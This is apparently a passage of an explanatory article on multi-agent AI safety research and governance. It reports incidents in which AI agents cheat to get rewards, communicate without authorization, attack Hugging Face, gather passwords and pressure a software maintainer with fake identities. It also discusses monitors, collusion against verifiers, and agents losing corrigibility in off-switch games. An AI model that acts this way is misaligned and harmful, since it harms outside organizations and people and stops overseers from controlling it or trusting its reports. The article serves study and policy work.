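The report also recommends documentation that goes beyond single models. "Ecosystem graphs" would record which products depend on which models and datasets, so that a regulator could see how much would break if one model failed. "Reward reports" would describe agents that keep learning after release.

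Agents would also need shared infrastructure, such as identifiers, secure communication and ways to undo actions. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to build whatever makes agents more useful, but too few tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. That shortfall may justify government support for these tools.

Liability is harder because someone must first be responsible for the harm. When several parties share responsibility, the law can already let the victim recover the full amount from any of them. But if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly nobody is liable, however many agents were involved.

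### Three incidents

Three incidents since the report came out bear on its list of risk factors.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a trade press account, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work of breaking into targets' systems. They targeted about 30 organizations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. The case is relevant to multi-agent security because the attackers used several Claude agents together, but the agents' goals didn't clash, since they were all working for the same people.

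The second incident provides much richer evidence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up an unauthorized message board, shared discoveries and divided up the work. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an independent investigation by METR, an AI research institute, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

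The agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking even though this could not raise their scores. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

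OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident. Two of them, cheating to obtain a reward and persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, can happen with a single agent. The other two, unauthorized communication and adopting other agents' goals, require a group, and they fit the report's concerns about network effects and emergent agency. Some agents even dropped their own tasks to gather access and passwords for the collective, though the group was far from a single coherent agent, and its members sometimes interfered with one another. The agent that obeyed "GO" trusted too much, whereas the report's concerns about trust are mostly about agents that trust too little.

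The incident also complicates Hammond and colleagues' recommendation to train agents in situations that reward cooperation. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together, and found that it became more common during one training run. Here the selection pressure came from teamwork, while the report mainly warns about competition.

The agents' interaction made the incident worse, but ordinary safeguards on individual agents might still have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI had not applied its usual protections to these tests. It later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

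The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the third case on July 28, 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

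One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Both are relevant to multi-agent security, but most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the case is mainly about a single agent behaving badly. AISI says it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't know how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood it was affecting the real world.

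Anderson, research strategist at the foundation that published the report, writes that none of this was unanticipated, and cites the report's warning that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual agent has. Anderson also says another paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warned of rogue swarms.

Anderson calls some of these conclusions somewhat speculative because OpenAI had turned off monitoring and weakened the models' refusals. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they corrupted one another. Anderson also cites a study that found it is currently easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents, and results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately with the same amount of computation.

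The report deserves some credit for taking such events seriously early, but a list this broad, with no dates or probabilities, was likely to match some later event.

### Governance since the report

Developers have been slow to adopt the main recommendation on testing. In August 2026, Anderson could cite only two multi-agent evaluations in the documents that companies publish about their models: some basic tests by Anthropic, and the business competition in which Claude formed cartels. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, including those from other agents.

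The foundation has meanwhile turned its ideas into a policy agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 presents the results of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and names five areas for action:

- Identify agents through standard IDs and registries of models.
- Evaluate how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
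- Monitor them continuously, with automatic containment that works at the speed of AI.
- Report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivize good behavior through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

Most of this follows the 2025 report closely, but it puts more emphasis on insurance and purchasing standards. The memo is weak evidence of outside influence, because the foundation co-hosted the workshop and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the report, commented on drafts.

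An Australian framework from August 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, is more independent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote it at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, with funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Their executive summary and introduction cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* but not Hammond's report, so it is unclear whether they drew on his work. The framework makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

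It does add the useful question of who has the power to act. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organization governs all the agents; in the second, several organizations accept common rules; and in the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An earlier report for the same project, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covered only agents under common governance.

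In the lake example, a single owner of both agents could order them to fish lightly. If two companies owned the agents, they could agree on the 3-point fine and appoint someone to collect it. On the open internet, there may be nobody to impose a fine, and Reid and colleagues think this is where controls move furthest out of any one organization's reach. But OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had full authority over them, and still took more than a week to notice the attack.

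## What has Hammond's mathematical research shown?

Hammond's mathematical research has shown that an AI agent that defers to humans when alone can stop deferring when another agent is present. He and his colleagues have also built tools to trace cause and effect between agents and to decide when a group acts like a single agent. Most of this work is on simplified games, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen.

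### Causal games

Suppose a government wants to know whether sending more people to university would help them. The answer depends partly on employers, who may change their hiring rules once they hear about the policy. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed causal games to handle such questions. These extend multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had introduced as a compact way to draw games. In a causal game, the arrows must also reflect cause and effect, so researchers can work out what happens when someone intervenes.

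Their main example has a worker and a firm. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and chooses whether to go to university. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 points by getting a job, but a hard worker loses 1 point by going to university and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 points by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

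In the diagram, the worker's temperament is a chance node, going to university and hiring are decision nodes, and each side's payoff is a utility node. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows the outcome of the node it comes from. The hiring decision therefore has an arrow from the university decision but none from temperament.

Hammond and colleagues then attach a mechanism node to each existing node to hold the rule that sets that node's value. For temperament, the rule is the 50% chance, and for the hiring decision, it could be "hire only people without degrees". Arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules depend on others. For instance, an arrow can show that the firm takes the worker's rule into account when choosing its own.

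These extra nodes distinguish two interventions that look the same. Suppose nobody goes to university and the firm would reject anyone who had. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the worker gets hired without a degree and the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule doesn't lower its payoff. Now the government forces the worker to go. If the firm has already fixed its rule, it rejects the worker, whose average payoff is −1.5 points, all from studying. If the firm hears about the policy first, it knows that a degree reveals nothing about temperament. Hiring everyone then gives it 0.5 points on average and rejecting everyone gives it −0.5, so it hires the worker, whose average payoff is 3.5.

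The 3-point fine at the lake likewise makes both agents fish lightly only if they know about it beforehand. If they don't, both fish heavily and each company gets −2.

Causal games also distinguish between forcing something and observing it. In another equilibrium of the job game, only hard workers go to university, the firm hires every graduate, and graduates get 4 points. But workers whom the government picks at random and sends to university get only 3.5 on average, because half of them are lazy. Since the game has several equilibria, a question about it can have several correct answers.

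Causal games require a lot of information. Hammond and colleagues assume that all the agents know how the game works, and the researcher must also know how the agents choose their strategies. Working out what would have happened under different circumstances requires even more, because many different internal processes can produce the same random behavior. Nobody can yet supply all this information for a group of agents built on language models, so causal games are currently more useful for making assumptions explicit than for predicting what such agents will do.

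In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) adapted two stricter versions of Nash equilibrium to these diagrams. One rules out threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out, such as a threat to empty the lake that would also harm the agent itself. The other requires each agent's strategy to remain good when the others make small mistakes. They also described open-source code for computing the results, though Hammond's part in the related software is easy to overstate.

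*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library that finds equilibria, calculates the effects of interventions and identifies what an agent has an incentive to learn or control. In one example, a model that predicts grades from a student's high school can have an incentive to respond to race, because race affects which school the student attended. Removing the school from the model's inputs removes that incentive. Hammond is not one of the paper's six authors, but he contributed theory that the library uses. He and his co-authors call the library "our codebase" in their 2023 paper, though it is unclear from the author lists whether he wrote any of the code.

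### The off-switch game

An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an "off-switch game" to show that an agent unsure of what a human wants can have good reason to be corrigible, because the human can veto a harmful action. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether this still holds with two agents.

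With one agent, the game has three moves. The agent can act, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. It isn't sure how good the action would be. The human knows, but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how irrational the human is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent defers when

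|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

If σ² and β are both 1, the agent defers to the human as long as μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it acts without asking, and below −0.5 it switches itself off. If the human is more erratic, with a β of 2, the upper limit falls to 0.25. A better-informed agent has a smaller σ², so it also defers less. This type of corrigibility may therefore weaken as an agent learns more, even when there is only one agent.

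In another version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the two-agent problem with a crisis between two countries. Each country's agent detects a threat to undersea cables and can act at once, wait for its government or switch itself off. The first number in each cell of the table is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
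| **First waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it defers. The same is true of the second agent if the first is off, so each is corrigible when alone. But if the second agent acts, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore an equilibrium, in which neither agent defers to its government.

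Both agents waiting is also an equilibrium, and a much better one, because each gets 6 points. Agrawal and colleagues still call the group incorrigible because their definition requires waiting to be a best choice in every equilibrium. That standard is sensible for a nuclear arsenal, but strict. An agent in this game should act only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act, so a reliable hotline between the governments might be enough to keep both waiting. The paper's theory also doesn't cover this example, because it assumes that all the agents answer to one human and receive the same actual payoff.

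The published version has a stronger example. A firm has two ad campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the firm gets 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. When σ² and β are both 1, each agent would narrowly prefer to wait if the other were off.

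Together, the agents don't wait. The first expects to do better by acting, both when the second acts (−0.10 instead of −0.18) and when it waits (0.41 instead of 0.39). If the first acts, the second also expects to do better by acting (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't randomize, so the objection about a better equilibrium doesn't apply. Yet each agent would expect more if both waited (0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10). Two agents with the same owner and the same goal can end up in something like a Prisoner's Dilemma just because they disagree about the facts.

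That disagreement is odd, however, because each agent knows the other's estimates but doesn't treat them as evidence about which campaign is better. Agents that discussed their estimates might come to agree, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they left out communication and learning. The manager could also prevent the agents from launching a campaign without approval, which would make their incentives matter much less.

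Corrigibility does carry over to the group when the values of the agents' actions add up. The second agent's choice then adds the same amount to the first agent's payoff whether the first acts, waits or switches off, so it can't change which of those three options is best for the first agent. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents and show that the reasoning extends to any number.

When the values of actions can't simply be added together, an agent has to consider how much its action changes the outcome, given what the other agent does. If the second campaign is running anyway, launching the first shifts 40% of the budget away from a campaign that the first agent expects to lose money. The agent expects to gain 0.4 × 0.48 from its own campaign and avoid a loss of 0.4 × 0.48 on the other, for a total gain of 0.384. The variance of that gain is only 0.32, so the limit for waiting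 falls from 0.5 to 0.16, and the agent acts.

Small departures from simple addition can be enough to cause this failure. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 would normally wait, but if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, the total of 0.55 is over the limit and the agent acts. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining values. They suggest designing systems so that the agents' contributions come close to adding up, or rewarding agents for waiting. The first suggestion has a drawback, since people often use several agents because their work fits together.

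### When is a group one agent?

The 2025 report warned that a group of AI agents might acquire goals that no member has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a way to check for this. They treat a group as a collective agent if a model with a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does, including how it reacts when someone changes its circumstances.

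The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and adjusts its predictions to reduce their errors. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither part maximizes the reward itself.

Suppose one action brings a reward 20% of the time and another 70% of the time. An accurate critic predicts those figures, and the actor picks the second action. If someone swaps the two chances, the critic's predictions change and the actor picks the first. A single agent that maximized reward would pick the same action as the actor in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds generally in their simple one-step version, where the critic predicts perfectly.

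A standard test, applied to the diagram with two separate parts, finds that neither part has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world that determines the reward. Modeling the two parts as one agent reveals that the system as a whole does have that incentive, which a safety check on the separate parts could miss.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 for each, so treating the pair as one agent wrongly rules out this equilibrium. The pair would count as one agent if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice.

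Jørgensen and colleagues also ran simulations with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens benefited from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world total, and each country set its level by a vote. The researchers changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax might, and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new levels. They compared its predictions with a baseline that assumed the levels would stay the same.

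| Voting method | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize citizens' total benefit, with payments that encourage honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result was expected because such a country provably behaves exactly like one agent, and the small error comes from estimating its preferences. The median vote result is more informative because it had no such guarantee. Random choice did worse than the baseline, probably largely because the model couldn't predict which citizen would be picked.

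The experiment therefore measured how useful it is to think of a country as an agent, not whether countries have minds or intentions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the framework to check whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other are secretly working together, but they didn't test it on language models. The framework also describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium, which agents that are still learning may never reach.

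### Serving a principal and cooperating with others

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), by Oliver Sourbut, Hammond and Harriet Wood, develops the distinction in Hammond's talk of the same name between control (serving one's principal) and cooperation (working well with other agents). The paper divides each into alignment (how similar the preferences are) and capability (how well the agents can satisfy them). It examines how these four measures determine the principals' welfare and how to estimate them from limited observations.

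At the lake, worse control could even help. If both agents disobeyed and fished lightly, each company would get 3 points instead of 1.

### Checking an AI that nobody trusts

Suppose a powerful AI system claims that two complicated networks are different, meaning that no relabeling of their points would make them match. A weaker verifier can't check this directly, but it can secretly pick one of the networks at random, shuffle the labels and ask which one it started with. The powerful system can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof.

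In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Sam Adam-Day studied how neural networks could learn to have such exchanges, in which a trusted but weak verifier questions one or more stronger provers that may be trying to mislead it. The paper puts earlier proposals into a common framework, adds new protocols and compares them theoretically. Hammond and Adam-Day then tested protocols on a toy problem about matching networks and a more realistic task in which language models judged whether computer code was correct. They report that the experiments support the theory.

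The main limitation is that a trained verifier doesn't automatically have the textbook guarantee. The textbook odds of 1 in 1,024 hold against any cheater because the verifier's choice is secret and random. A neural network may learn to catch the provers used in training but still fail to catch a new one. Using several provers lets the verifier compare their answers, but this helps less if they collude.

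### Earlier work on verification and blame

Three of Hammond's 2021 papers belong to the more traditional side of his research. In one of them, *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Julian Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues studied how to check whether a property, such as "the lake never collapses", holds when agents act rationally and chance plays a part. They proved the problem is extremely hard in the worst case, but no harder than the corresponding problem for a single decision-maker.

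*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Hammond, Alessandro Abate and colleagues, is about agents that must learn how their environment works. Temporal logic is a precise language for goals that unfold over time, such as "always leave enough fish, and eventually fill the boat". The paper introduced the first learning method for several agents with such goals and proved that it works under certain conditions, though the experiments were preliminary.

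Hammond also wrote *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* with Vaishak Belle of the University of Edinburgh. They built a system that learns models of moral decisions from data and can quickly calculate how much blame a decision deserves. They compared its judgments with people's in lung cancer staging, teamwork and trolley problems, in which someone must choose who is harmed. Agreement with people's judgments is a useful check, but it doesn't show that those judgments are right.
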